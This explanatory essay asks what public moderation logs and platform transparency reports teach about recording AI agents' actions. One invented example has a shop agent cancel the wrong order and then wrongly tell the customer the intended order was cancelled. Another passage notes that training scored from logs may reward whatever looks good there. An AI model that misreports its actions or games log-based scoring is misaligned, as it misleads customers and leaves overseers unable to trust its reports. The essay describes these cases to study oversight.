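# What public moderation logs teach about transparency records for AI agents' actions

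## What do moderation logs and AI agents' action logs record?

A moderation log lists the actions that moderators take in an online community, such as removing a post or banning a member. Some communities let anyone read theirs. Wikipedia keeps an edit history for every page, which stores each version with the author and time of the change. Large platforms also publish transparency reports, which are periodic totals of the company's own decisions. Communities and platforms have published records like these for about two decades.

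The people who build and deploy AI agents now face the same choices about what to record and who may read it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools, with limited human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) contrasts language models that only produce content on request with agents, which plan how to reach an open-ended goal and then carry out the plan using search engines, spreadsheets and other programs. An action log records what an agent does as it works. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it. An overseer is a person or system that approves, monitors, corrects or stops the agent.

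### What one entry contains

A log entry records a single action. Lemmy is free forum software that independent groups run on their own servers. Its *Type Alias ModBan* defines a ban entry with fields for the moderator, the banned person, the server and the time, plus optional fields for a reason and an expiry date. In a sample message in Lemmy's documentation, *Introduction*, the user lemmy_beta bans lemmy_alpha from one community over a "spam post", sets an expiry time and orders the deletion of lemmy_alpha's earlier posts. A moderator lifts the ban by sending the original message again inside an "Undo", so the reversal is a separate action with a named author.

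Readers can also filter the log. Lemmy's *Type Alias GetModlog* lists filters by moderator, by the person acted on, and by community, post or type of action. Seeing many of a moderator's removals together might reveal how they moderate, which a single removal rarely does. Version 0.18.2 of Lemmy has a setting that lets sites hide moderators' names from ordinary readers, who then also lose the filter by moderator. Reddit's log records similar basic information. In redditwarp, a software library for reading Reddit's data, the fields of each entry include an identifier, a time, an action and a moderator's name. Researchers have used such logs to study how moderators behave.

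These logs don't clearly identify the rule behind each action. "Spam post" is free text, so the reader has to guess which rule the moderator had in mind. EU law requires more of platforms. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) explains that one article of the Digital Services Act requires periodic reports with totals, and another requires a statement of reasons for each decision. This statement explains the decision to the user whose content or account the platform restricts. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database. The European Commission's *Welcome to the DSA Transparency Database!* says readers can follow decisions there almost in real time.

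The European Commission's *API and Schema* includes a complete sample record. The platform has to state whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, explain why, and describe the facts it relied on in up to 5,000 characters. Other fields cover the source of the complaint and how far the decision was automated. The sample identifies the platform as the decision-maker, but has no field for the employee who decided or for the post itself.

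Wikipedia's edit history also records little about why edits were made, since editors' summaries are optional and free-form. It records the results of edits better, because the software stores the full text of each version. A reader can compare two versions and see exactly which words changed, whatever the editor wrote in the summary.

A transparency report gives summary figures, not entries for individual decisions. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has rows for categories of illegal content and columns for figures such as the number of notices received and the median time to act on them. The largest platforms report every six months and most others every year, and each report must stay public for at least five years. If a company corrects its figures, the older version must also stay public, with its date. The Czech Telecommunication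 Office's *Transparency Reports* also lists accounts removed, the accuracy of automated moderation and information on the moderation teams among the required contents.

In its simplest form, an agent's action log has one entry for each time the agent uses a tool. The table compares it with the older records.

| Record | Who acted | When | On what | Under which rule | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
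| Moderation log (Lemmy ban) | The moderator, unless the site hides names | Time of the ban | The banned account | Free-text reason, optional | Ban on or off, with any expiry date |
| Statement of reasons (EU database) | The platform | Date of the decision | Type and date of the content | A law or a contract term, with an explanation | Removal, demotion, suspension or another restriction |
| Edit history (Wikipedia) | The editor's account | Time of the edit | The page | Free-text summary, optional | Full text before and after |
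| Transparency report (EU template) | The platform | A half-year or a year | A category of content | The category only | Totals and median times |
| Action log (AI agent) | The agent, ideally with its version | Time of each tool use | The tool and the input the agent gave it | None, unless the designer adds a field | The tool's output |

### One mistake, written four ways

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer messages about orders. On Tuesday 3 March 2026, a customer has two open orders, a kettle (number 2041) and a set of glasses for a wedding that weekend (number 2057). She asks the shop to cancel the kettle. The agent cancels the glasses instead, refunds €64 and tells her it has cancelled the kettle, which arrives on Friday.

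As a moderation-log entry, the event might look like this:

> 3 March 2026, 14:07. Support agent. Cancelled order 2057. Reason: customer request.

Nothing in this entry looks wrong, because the customer did ask for a cancellation, so someone who has only the log will overlook it. Someone who also has her complaint can use the entry to establish that the agent, not a clerk, cancelled the glasses at 14:07.

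An edit history would treat the order as a page with versions:

> Order 2057, version 4. 3 March 2026, 14:07, support agent. Status: "packing" → "cancelled". Refund: €0 → €64. Summary: customer request.

The reader can now open version 3 and find the glasses, the address and the delivery date. Staff can also revert the change (restore the state before it), although that will not help much if the shop has since sold its last set. The word "kettle" does not appear in this history. It appears in the history of order 2041, which has no entry for 3 March. Half of the mistake was something the agent failed to do, and a list of changes does not record that.

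In the shop's quarterly report the event disappears into a line of totals:

> January to March 2026. Orders cancelled by the agent: 18,240. Cancellations reversed by staff after complaints: 212. Median handling time: 40 seconds.

A reader can use these (invented) figures to work out a reversal rate of about 1.2% and compare it with the previous quarter's, which none of the other versions allows. But the reader cannot find order 2057 or tell how many wrong cancellations nobody complained about.

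The remaining version is the transcript, the full text of an agent's run, with inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. It opens with the customer's message about the kettle. The agent then calls a search tool, which returns two order numbers with their dates but no item names. The agent assumes in its reasoning that she means the newer order. It passes that order's number, 2057, to the cancellation tool, receives a confirmation, and tells her that the kettle order has been cancelled.

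Only this record shows the likely cause, which is that the search tool leaves out item names and the agent guessed instead of opening both orders to check. The missing lookup is also easier to notice, because the reader can see where it should have happened. But the reasoning is text the model generated before it acted, and it may not match what drove the choice. The record is long and includes the customer's name and address.

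### What a log adds to accountability

No one has to answer for the glasses in any of these versions. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces the word "accountability" back to bookkeeping and to the survey of property that William I ordered in England in 1085, but defines it as much more than record-keeping. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever hears the actor's account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

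Bovens defines accountability narrowly because, in his view, the word used loosely resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and is useless for establishing whether a given official is accountable. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens holds that without that possibility an account is only non-committal information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anybody but still obtain redress.

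On this definition, transparency alone is not enough, because records can be open without any particular forum examining them. Lemmy's documentation, for example, states that administrators have complete control over their own servers and can delete content or ban users arbitrarily, and it offers the moderation log as a source of transparency about this. Yet in the project's own official venues, the code of conduct forbids complaints about bans in the channel and requires users to raise objections privately with a moderator. The documentation's remedy for users who think an administrator is censoring them is to move to another server or start one. Moderation decisions are therefore public, but users must question them in private, and the main consequence is that people leave.

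In the shop example, the actor is the operator, because Bovens has persons and organisations in mind and the operator is the one that can pay compensation or lose customers. The forum might be the customer, a manager or a consumer authority. A log shows any of them the conduct and, if it includes a transcript, part of an explanation. The duty to explain and the consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a contract or a company rule.

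A manager can ask a moderator what they were thinking when they took an action. The manager can ask an agent too, but unless the agent kept some memory of the run, it will generate a new answer from the log. An agent's record therefore has to include more of the explanation than a moderator's does.

### How an agent differs from a moderator

Kolt argues that monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Such agents differ clearly from a volunteer forum moderator, but less from a large platform. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) analyzed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms in the EU database, too many for people to read one by one, and found that software enforced the vast majority of the decisions automatically.

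The larger difference may be in the kind of action recorded. Lemmy's documentation lists ten actions that a moderator or administrator can take on a post or a user, from locking a thread to deleting an account. An agent with a web browser and a payment account has no such list, and each of its steps depends on earlier ones. The error in cancelling order 2057 occurred one step earlier, in a search that returned too little. A reader can judge most removals from a single log entry, but would miss this error by judging the agent's entries one at a time.

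Private data is a harder problem for agents' records than for moderation logs. Moderators mostly act on posts that other people could already see. The Commission instructs platforms to keep personal data out of the statements they submit, and regularly checks the database for it. A transcript from the shop is mostly personal data. Somebody could black out the customer's name and address and leave the word "kettle", but they would have to do this for every transcript. Where an agent handles medical or legal matters, the private details may themselves be the evidence.

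The question of who acted is more complicated when an agent runs as many copies. If one moderator on a team of ten removes far more posts than the others, filtering the log by moderator will show this, and the team can talk to that person or dismiss them. The shop, however, may run hundreds of copies of its agent at once, all with the same model, instructions and search tool. If one copy guesses when item names are missing, the rest probably will too, so comparing copies won't reveal the problem. It is more useful to compare versions of the model, or the weeks before and after someone changed the search tool, but a reader can do this only if the entries include those details. An advantage of identical copies is that one repair to the tool corrects them all.

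Moderators who know that others will read their log may choose their words more carefully or avoid actions that look bad. Developers can change an agent's behaviour further through training, which adjusts the model itself to make behaviour that scored well more likely. If the score comes from the log, training may reward whatever looks good there. Suppose the shop's developer counts a request as a success when the agent closes it quickly and no complaint follows within two days. The run of 3 March, including the confident message about the kettle, then scores as a success because the customer noticed nothing until Friday.

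## Have public logs made moderators and editors more accountable?

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. The site logs every action that moderators take with its built-in tools, but only moderators of the same subreddit can read the log. To publish its log, a subreddit has to invite publicmodlogs, a bot that copies the entries to a feed anyone can read. The feed covers only the last three months, so a longer record exists only if somebody keeps saving the entries. Several research groups have used these feeds to learn a good deal about how moderators behave, but cases in which moderators had to answer for their actions are harder to find.

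### What researchers found in Reddit's logs

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Juneja, Rama Subramanian and Mitra (2020) studied whether Reddit moderators followed the Santa Clara Principles, which ask platforms to publish figures on their moderation, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Reddit had announced in 2018 that it was aligning its practices with these principles. The researchers collected public logs from 204 subreddits over five months, covering more than half a million removals. Human moderators made some of these removals, and AutoModerator, a Reddit program that applies rules written by each subreddit's moderators, made others.

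The moderators often weren't accountable. Many had set AutoModerator to remove comments containing words on a list, or posts by newcomers with too little karma, the score an account earns from other users' votes. None of the subreddits stated these practices in its rules, and nobody notified the users, so a newcomer could follow every stated rule and still have a post removed for low karma.

All 204 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, so their moderators were presumably among the more open ones on Reddit. Even so, the public log did little for a user whose post was removed, because that user would have to suspect the removal, know that the log existed and find the right entry. An EU statement of reasons avoids this problem because it goes directly to the user.

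The team also interviewed 13 moderators, who disagreed about how transparent they should be. Part of the problem was Reddit's app and design, which often made it hard for them to tell users anything, and there was no standard process for appeals. In Bovens's terms, a user who did find the entry had evidence of the conduct but no forum that was required to hear the complaint.

Public logs also often give no clear reason for a decision. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from the public logs of 24 subreddits over five years. Moderators or bots had left a reason that the researchers could interpret for only 594,000 of the roughly 3.7 million comments involved, or about one in six. About 40% of the comments were in the log only because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, so readers can't infer anything about an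 individual comment from its presence there.

A removal reason can be very informative, though most entries include nothing comparable. One user wrote that some people were "too entrenched in education", and AutoModerator removed the comment with the reason "Transgender Topic ban; Matched: 'tren'". Readers can see from this that the subreddit bans a topic, that a program enforces the ban by matching letters, and that this match was wrong. In another subreddit, a filter for racist language caught the word "europoor" in a joke about keeping one's body fat until spring.

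The logs also show who corrected whom. Alipour and colleagues call a case disputed when at least two moderators take conflicting actions on the same comment, and they find this in about one case in seven. Typically a bot removed the comment and a person restored it. The paper reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, but also that cases involving any bot make up only 46% of the disputed actions. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how typical the pattern is. It is fairly clear that bots leaned more towards removal than people did, since 95% of the bots' first actions in disputes were removals, compared with 31% of the human moderators'.

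Moderators of the same subreddit restored these comments. They could read the log whether or not it was public, and they could reverse the bot's decisions. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who stepped in had served 51 days longer on average. The paper calls this "a hierarchy of competence". A 51-day difference seems like weak evidence for that, but the pattern does suggest that the checking happened inside the team. Publishing the log let researchers count the corrections, but nothing in the data suggests that it caused moderators to make them.

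Alipour and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether an outsider could have judged these decisions from the record, although they designed it to see whether language models could moderate. They gave six models a comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. On a score where guessing gets about 0.5, the best model reached 0.61 on decisions that human moderators hadn't disputed and about 0.51 on those where they had disagreed with each other. Newer and larger models would probably do better. But the models lacked the surrounding conversation and the user's history, which moderators often rely on, and a member of the public reading the feed would lack much the same information.

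### What nobody sees without a log

Even with these shortcomings, a public log shows users more than they could observe without one. When a moderator removes a comment, users see the word "[removed]" in its place. When a moderator approves a comment that a filter had held back, it looks like any other comment. Only the banned user and the moderation team can see a ban.

*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) measured how much of moderators' work is visible to non-moderators. The researchers obtained full logs from 126 subreddits, covering over three million actions by more than 900 moderator accounts. The paper describes these logs as private, but publicmodlogs was already publishing 84 of them, and the moderators of the other 42 subreddits shared theirs with the researchers. The researchers sorted 64 types of action by how much effort a non-moderator would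 need to notice them. In the median subreddit, 43% of human moderators' actions were practically impossible to notice, and this share ranged from 9% to 94% across subreddits. Only 23% of the actions in the median subreddit were easy to see.

Approvals make up most of the hidden part. On the paper's daily averages, human moderators across all the subreddits removed 2,298 posts and comments a day and approved 2,176. An outsider who counts only removals therefore misses that moderators approve almost as much as they remove. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed nine of every ten comments submitted, and the moderators then screened them by hand and approved the acceptable ones. With the approvals included, this looks more like holding comments for review than the mass censorship that the removals alone might suggest. Users might still object to the review, but for different reasons.

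The same applies to an AI agent whose log holds only its completed actions. If an agent asks a person for permission forty times and is refused once, a log showing only the refusal would give a misleading picture of the overseer. If the log left out all the requests, readers couldn't tell that anyone was overseeing the agent.

Logs can also show how a team divides its work. Among the 36 subreddits with at least ten human moderators, Li and colleagues found that a few people usually did most of the work. In one news community, a single moderator did 72% of it, so a complaint about that community's moderators is mostly about one person. Members can only know this if the log names moderators. Because naming them risks harassment, Li and colleagues warn against making all moderation work visible.

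The logs did not record whether the actor was a person or a program, though a single extra field would have done so. Both research teams had to guess, largely by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the account's name. Li and colleagues also inspected the profiles of accounts that took more than 3,000 actions in a day, and asked the moderators when they were still unsure. By their count, bots performed 73% of all the actions.

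Even the full log leaves out moderators' replies to users and the discussions in which they settle hard cases. Moderators are most likely to explain their decisions there, so the log lacks most of their explanations and justifications.

Public logs do have one advantage over private sharing, because they let outsiders investigate questions that the moderators never thought of and may not welcome. For example, researchers have combined the public logs of 340 subreddits with the content that stayed up to examine whether human moderators or bots are more likely to remove posts from throwaway accounts (accounts opened for brief use, often for anonymity). Such a study is effectively an audit, and the moderators don't have to agree to its question first.

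### Which communities publish

A problem with all of these studies is that subreddits choose whether to publish their logs. The 24 in Alipour and colleagues' sample are mainly political or controversial, among them r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Of the 84 public logs that Li and colleagues used, many came from communities that discussed cryptocurrency, hosted adult content, or strongly opposed censorship. None were large. To get a broader sample, the researchers asked the moderators of 400 random subreddits for their logs and offered to anonymise the data, but only 42 shared them.

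In *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024) examined a version of the logs that Juneja's team had gathered in 2018, covering 187 subreddits. The small ones were disproportionately about cryptocurrency or link-sharing, where moderators mostly filter spam. The researchers suggest that such communities have a particular incentive to show that they moderate openly. That seems plausible, since people with money in a coin may well suspect moderators of deleting bad news about it. The logs don't cover many of the subreddits that most Reddit users would recognise, such as AskReddit, news, worldnews, politics and funny.

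The choice to publish logs could bias the results in either direction. If moderators with little to hide are the ones who publish, the unstated rules that Juneja's team found are probably more common elsewhere. Communities may also publish because their members already distrust the moderators, in which case the published logs may contain more disputes than usual. Both could be true at once, so the figure of one disputed case in seven may not hold beyond the 24 argumentative subreddits studied.

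Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the logs with a separate archive of Reddit comments, in which a removed comment shows up as "[removed]". Across 129 subreddits that appeared in both, the two counts of removals matched fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. The logs therefore seem to record roughly the removals that happened. This check was possible only because removals also leave a trace outside the logs.

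They also looked at how removals grow with a community's size, using the formula

$$R = R_0 N^{\beta}$$

where *R* is the number of removals, *N* is the number of active users, and *R*₀ is a constant. An exponent β of 1 would mean that removals grow in proportion to users. The archive gave 1.18 and the public logs 1.17, so a community with ten times the users has about fifteen times the removals. The paper treats the logs as independent confirmation that removals outpace growth. That is a little generous, because the 95% confidence interval for the logs runs from 0.94 to 1.41 and so includes plain proportional growth. In any case, a match in the number of removals can't tell anyone whether the subreddits that don't publish have more secret rules than the ones that do.

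A bigger gap for the question of accountability is that none of these studies compares the same subreddits before and after they invited the bot. The research therefore can't show whether moderators become more careful, more timid or no different once strangers can read their log. The studies also don't report any moderators who rewrote a rule or lost their position because of something in the feed. That may have happened, but the researchers were mostly studying practices and had no power over the moderators.

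Logs of AI agents will have the same selection problem if operators can choose whether to publish them. The operators who volunteer may be the careful ones, or those whose customers already have doubts, and in either case their logs would tell us little about other operators.

### How Wikipedia's readers use its edit histories

Wikipedia doesn't have this selection problem, because the software publishes the history of every article by default. For most of Wikipedia's existence, when someone edited without logging in, the history showed their internet address instead of an account name. An address can reveal more than an account name does, because companies and public bodies register blocks of addresses and anyone can look up the owner.

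In August 2007 Virgil Griffith, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, released WikiScanner, a tool that let users type in an organisation's name and see which of millions of anonymous Wikipedia edits had come from its network. One of the best-known cases involved Diebold, a voting machine maker. In 2005 someone at a Diebold IP address had deleted 15 paragraphs from the article about the company, including criticism of its machines. Another editor soon put the text back and told the anonymous editor to stop.

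The edit history alone was enough to repair the article in 2005. The embarrassment came two years later, when Griffith combined the history with a second set of data and journalists searched the results, though all the information had been public the whole time. The press was the forum and bad publicity was the consequence, and both depended on one student deciding to build a tool.

WikiScanner could link an edit to a network, but it couldn't show who was typing or whether their employer knew. It also couldn't trace editors who logged in, because the public history gives only their account names. Griffith could not build the same tool from new edits today, because Wikipedia now gives people who haven't logged in a temporary account name and shows their addresses only to certain trusted users. This protects many ordinary people who fix a spelling mistake from their home connection, but it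 makes it harder to catch another company doing what Diebold did.

Most vandalism on Wikipedia is cruder and can be stopped without anyone knowing who the vandal is. *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*, a 2010 paper by R. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes (announced in Geiger 2009), reconstructs the banning of one anonymous vandal from the records that people and programs left behind. According to Lisle's (2020) summary of the paper, the vandal made 20 false edits in an hour.

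No single volunteer dealt with all of them. Several used Huggle, an unofficial program that queues recent edits and lets the user undo one and warn its author with a single click. Huggle moves an edit up the queue if it deletes a lot of text, if its author is anonymous, or if other volunteers have already reverted or warned that author. Each warning goes on the author's talk page, a public page attached to the account or address. According to passages from the paper that Vaseva copied into *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"*, a green "1" next to an edit shows the next Huggle user that its author already has a first-level warning, so that user does not need to look through the vandal's earlier edits.

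Administrators generally won't block anyone who has had fewer than four warnings. Once this vandal had four, a volunteer reported the case on a page that administrators watch, and Huggle attached three of the bad edits as evidence. The vandal continued, and the volunteer caught another edit. Because he was not an administrator, Huggle could only add the new edit to his report. Then an administrator who was also using Huggle came across the vandal. The program detected the open report and displayed a prompt to issue a temporary block. After the administrator did so, a bot removed another volunteer's report, which was now out of date.

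This system has much more in place than the Reddit feed to turn a record into a consequence. Volunteers read new edits all day, and software ranks which ones they see first. Each volunteer can see from a count of warnings how earlier ones judged an editor, and can use a reporting page to alert somebody who can block. Without that last person, the vandal would have gone on editing, even though every edit was recorded.

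This was one case, and it ended in a ban, so it can't show how often vandals get away. Geiger and Ribes also point out that volunteers can patrol an article while knowing little or nothing about its subject. This works well for spotting a blanked page, but probably much less well for spotting a changed date or a plausible invented quotation. They describe decisions about whom to exclude as "inherently moral", and a few of these decisions are built into Huggle, which treats anonymous editors as more suspicious than registered ones. By default, Huggle also hides edits by bots and other Huggle users, so the people most likely to check those edits don't see them, even though they are public.

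### What Wikipedia asks of bots and AI agents

Bots do a large share of this work. In "The Lives of Bots", a chapter in *Critical Point of View* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2011), Geiger reports that bots made about 16% of all edits to the English-language Wikipedia and about half of the edits to the page where volunteers report vandals. Wikipedia therefore had to decide early how a program should appear in a record designed for people.

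Before a bot may edit Wikipedia, its operator must describe the task in an application to the Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced editors. The bot must have its own account, so that readers can tell its edits from its operator's. The operator remains responsible for what the bot does, which includes answering complaints and repairing damage. If the bot causes problems, an administrator can block its account, and the operator can still edit and discuss what went wrong.

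The need for a responsible human became obvious in 2006, when AntiVandalBot, a program that reverted vandalism, appeared as a candidate for the committee that settles Wikipedia's most serious disputes. The statement to voters said that "my overseers ensure that all concerns are promptly responded to". The bot's operator, an administrator named Tawker, denied that he was acting through it and hinted that it had become self-aware. When an editor deleted the candidacy, the bot restored it. Some people played along and others were annoyed, but nobody seriously doubted that complaints should go to Tawker.

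Geiger's main example is HagermanBot, whose task sounds uncontroversial. Editors are supposed to sign their comments on discussion pages, and the bot added a signature when they forgot. Tawker, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, asked the bot's operator for a demonstration and a technical detail and approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor took part in the discussion. The bot began running on 3 December 2006.

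Editors had long added missing signatures by hand, to some comments and sometimes weeks late, and hardly anybody minded. When people noticed a bot doing this immediately to every unsigned comment, they objected, and the argument soon turned to what rights editors had against a program. It led to a way for editors to opt out. One administrator summed up the new understanding as "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

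This is one of the clearest cases of accountability in the older records. The edits appeared under the bot's own name, the people affected could see them and knew who ran it, and their objections changed how it worked. The problem had not been caught during approval, when one person checked whether the bot would do its task correctly, because the objections were about scale and consent. The public record made up for this thin review, but only because the bot worked where people were bound to see its edits.

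Labels can also make a bot less visible. The Institute of Network Cultures chapter describes how an account's edits disappear from the usual lists of recent changes once it has the official bot flag, so that volunteers don't waste time reviewing them. Each article's history still includes every edit. Hiding the edits from those lists is sensible for a bot that adds signatures, but if a program's next edit is harder to predict, volunteers stop seeing its changes there just as approval lets it work at full speed.

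AI agents are that less predictable kind of program. The bot rules cover an agent that edits Wikipedia without a person checking each edit, so its operator needs approval first. But the approval process suits programs with a narrow task. Geiger and Ribes define bots as software that performs "algorithmically-defined tasks", and a reviewer can test whether a program adds signatures to unsigned comments. If an operator asks to run an agent that will "improve articles about Welsh rivers", a trial on five articles gives the reviewer little evidence of how it will edit a sixth. The agent might correct a river's length, rewrite a history section or cite a book that doesn't exist.

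Editors of the English-language Wikipedia have dealt with part of this by looking at the text instead of the author. In 2025 they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if a language model evidently wrote it and no person reviewed it. The signs include references to works that don't exist and leftover phrases the model addressed to whoever asked for the article.

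They need signs like these because the edit history records which account made an edit, but not who or what was operating it. HagermanBot was easy to hold accountable partly because its operator had declared it as a bot. If someone runs an agent under an ordinary account without disclosing it, the history will look like that of an unusually busy person. Volunteers then have to notice the suspicious activity, ask about it, and find an administrator willing to block the account, much as they did with the vandal.

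## What do platforms' transparency reports show, and what do they leave out?

Readers can look up a single action on Wikipedia and in Reddit's public feeds, but large platforms started by publishing totals. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google began publishing figures on governments' requests around 2010 and Twitter followed in 2012. These early reports were voluntary, so each company decided what to count.

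In May 2018 a coalition of organisations, academics and advocates drew up the Santa Clara Principles, the standard that Juneja's team later applied to Reddit's moderators. Under the principles, a company should publish how many posts it removes and how many accounts it suspends, temporarily or permanently, for breaking its rules, according to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*. The company should also explain to all users what it prohibits, notify affected users and let them appeal.

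A company could publish all of those numbers without revealing whether its removals were right. A second edition of the Principles followed in 2021, and two researchers, Urman and Makhortykh, later compared large platforms' reports with it. According to *The DSA Transparency Database*, they found that Snapchat complied fully, while many platforms fell short on how they handle users' flags. Their comparison covered what the reports disclose. Checking whether the numbers are correct requires a second source, which now exists for Snapchat.

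### Germany and the hard-to-find form

Germany made transparency reports compulsory in 2018 under its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). The law required social networks to remove illegal posts within 24 hours or seven days of a complaint, depending on the offence, or face fines of up to €50 million, as Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’* explained. Networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months, according to a statement on the German parliament's website.

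The first reports covered January to June 2018. In that period, users complained about 1,704 items on Facebook, compared with roughly 265,000 on Twitter and 215,000 on YouTube.

Facebook had plenty of German users, so its low number probably came from the way it collected complaints. Twitter and YouTube let people make a NetzDG complaint from the ordinary menu for reporting a post, while Facebook had a separate form. According to NYU Stern's *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*, the German justice ministry blamed the low number on this form, which was complicated and not easy to find. Most people who saw an illegal post presumably used the normal report button, and Facebook left those complaints out. Facebook (2018) disclosed this in the text above its tables, which cover only the 886 reports made through the form, each of which could name several posts.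 Raab noted for the European Audiovisual Observatory that in the second round of transparency reports, Facebook counted about 500 complaints and YouTube about 251,000.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. In a press release quoted by Basic Thinking (2019), the office said Facebook's transparency report listed only a fraction of users' complaints and so gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how Facebook dealt with it. The office also found gaps in the information about reviewers' language skills, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019).

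Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter implemented the law. They argue that a company controls transparency through what it publishes, how it presents data and how it designs its forms. They connect this to dark patterns, design techniques that manipulate users. They find the regulator's attention to the design of the complaint form the most interesting aspect of the fine, and suggest that regulators could police misleading design more generally.

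Their argument seems right to me as far as the count goes: moving a form changed it by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

That factor is only a guess, because nobody knows how many complaints an easier form would have drawn. Twitter's larger number also isn't a reliable measure of illegal content. According to figures collected by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, Twitter acted on about 11% of the items users complained about, compared with 21% for Facebook and 27% for YouTube. An easy form probably attracts more weak complaints. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the first reports were unsuitable as a basis for developing this law or similar ones.

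Still, unlike the Reddit feeds, the German system had an authority that could examine the report and impose a penalty. The figures from Twitter and YouTube also mattered, because without them 1,704 complaints would have looked less odd.

### How a decision reaches the EU's database

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a record of each decision as well as periodic totals. Platforms must send users a statement of reasons and also file it in the European Commission's public database "without undue delay". Large platforms file automatically through a direct connection between their software and the database. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, could file from 25 September 2023, and the duty has applied to other online platforms since February 2024.

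*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. In January 2024 the database had 33 fields about the content and the decision, by Kaushal and colleagues' count. Platforms filled in 23 of them by choosing from a list and the other ten with free text. Only eight fields were always mandatory, while 11 were mandatory under certain conditions and eight were optional. The documentation was unclear about the remaining six.

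The database omits some important information. The law requires the user's statement to explain how to contest the decision, but the database has no field for this. The 2024 list also had no field for whether the platform later reversed the decision. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that platforms also can't mark an account as the target of a restriction. They must choose "other" as the type of content and explain in free text, so a researcher who wants to count suspended accounts must first sort through each platform's labels.

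In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements that 367 platforms had submitted to the database over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The 3.8 billion figure doesn't measure how much speech platforms suppress. Google Shopping alone filed more than a billion of the 1.49 billion statements in the database's first 100 days. In Kaushal and colleagues' sample, the most common reason it gave was promotional text laid over a product photo.

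### What the audits found

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that very large platforms of all kinds filed over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8% of them and illegality in 0.2%. A platform can remove an illegal post under its own terms without deciding whether it broke the law, so the 0.2% figure doesn't show how common illegal content was.

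The explanations were worse than the categories. Platforms can use up to 5,000 characters to give the facts behind a decision, but Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for all posts and one for all accounts. The sentence for posts was "This content was determined to violate terms of use". Google Shopping pasted the same paragraph into 99.5% of its statements. These texts give users little basis for an appeal. AliExpress was the main exception. It gave reasons such as a wrongly selected brand name, but mostly in Chinese.

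Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analyzed 156 million statements that social media platforms filed over two months. They found that automated moderation dominated on every platform except X, formerly Twitter. But TikTok filed more than 60% of these statements, so a statistical model that pools the platforms mostly describes TikTok. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci raise this objection in *The DSA Transparency Database* and compare the platforms individually.

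One audit compared all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. X's report listed 2.05 million actions over 54 days, but X filed only 466,400 statements in the 100 days of the study. X reported that software took about three-quarters of its actions against accounts, yet in the database it marked every decision as made without automation. It also claimed to have made every decision on the day the content appeared, and labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for content such as AI-generated images.

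Other mismatches look more like disagreements about what terms mean. Facebook's report attributed 94% of its removals of ordinary posts to automation, yet none of its statements described a decision as fully automated. Facebook chose "partially automated", perhaps because people later check samples of the software's work. The auditors disagreed with that use of the term because no person takes part in the removal itself. TikTok's report put automatic removals at 45%, compared with 95% in the database, but the two periods overlapped by only a few days.

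*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) re-examined the database to see whether platforms had addressed the early concerns by the time of a major election. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reported that the problems remained a year after the launch.

### The standard templates

In November 2024 the European Commission adopted new rules for platforms' own transparency reports. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to collect the figures for these reports in a machine-readable Commission template, and the first of these reports came out in early 2026. The Commission matched the database's categories to the template. Officials expected this to allow consistency checks between the database and the reports, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

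Besides the number of removals, the template requires platforms to report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. They must also estimate how much users were exposed to content that broke the rules, for example as a share of all views. For automated tools, they must report accuracy, precision and recall, three measures of error. If a platform corrects its report, readers can compare the versions. For example, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) links to the original, which it replaced after about a month.

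Trujillo and colleagues ran the consistency check on the first standard reports, which cover July to December 2025, and the 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for that period. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. Its two columns should roughly agree.

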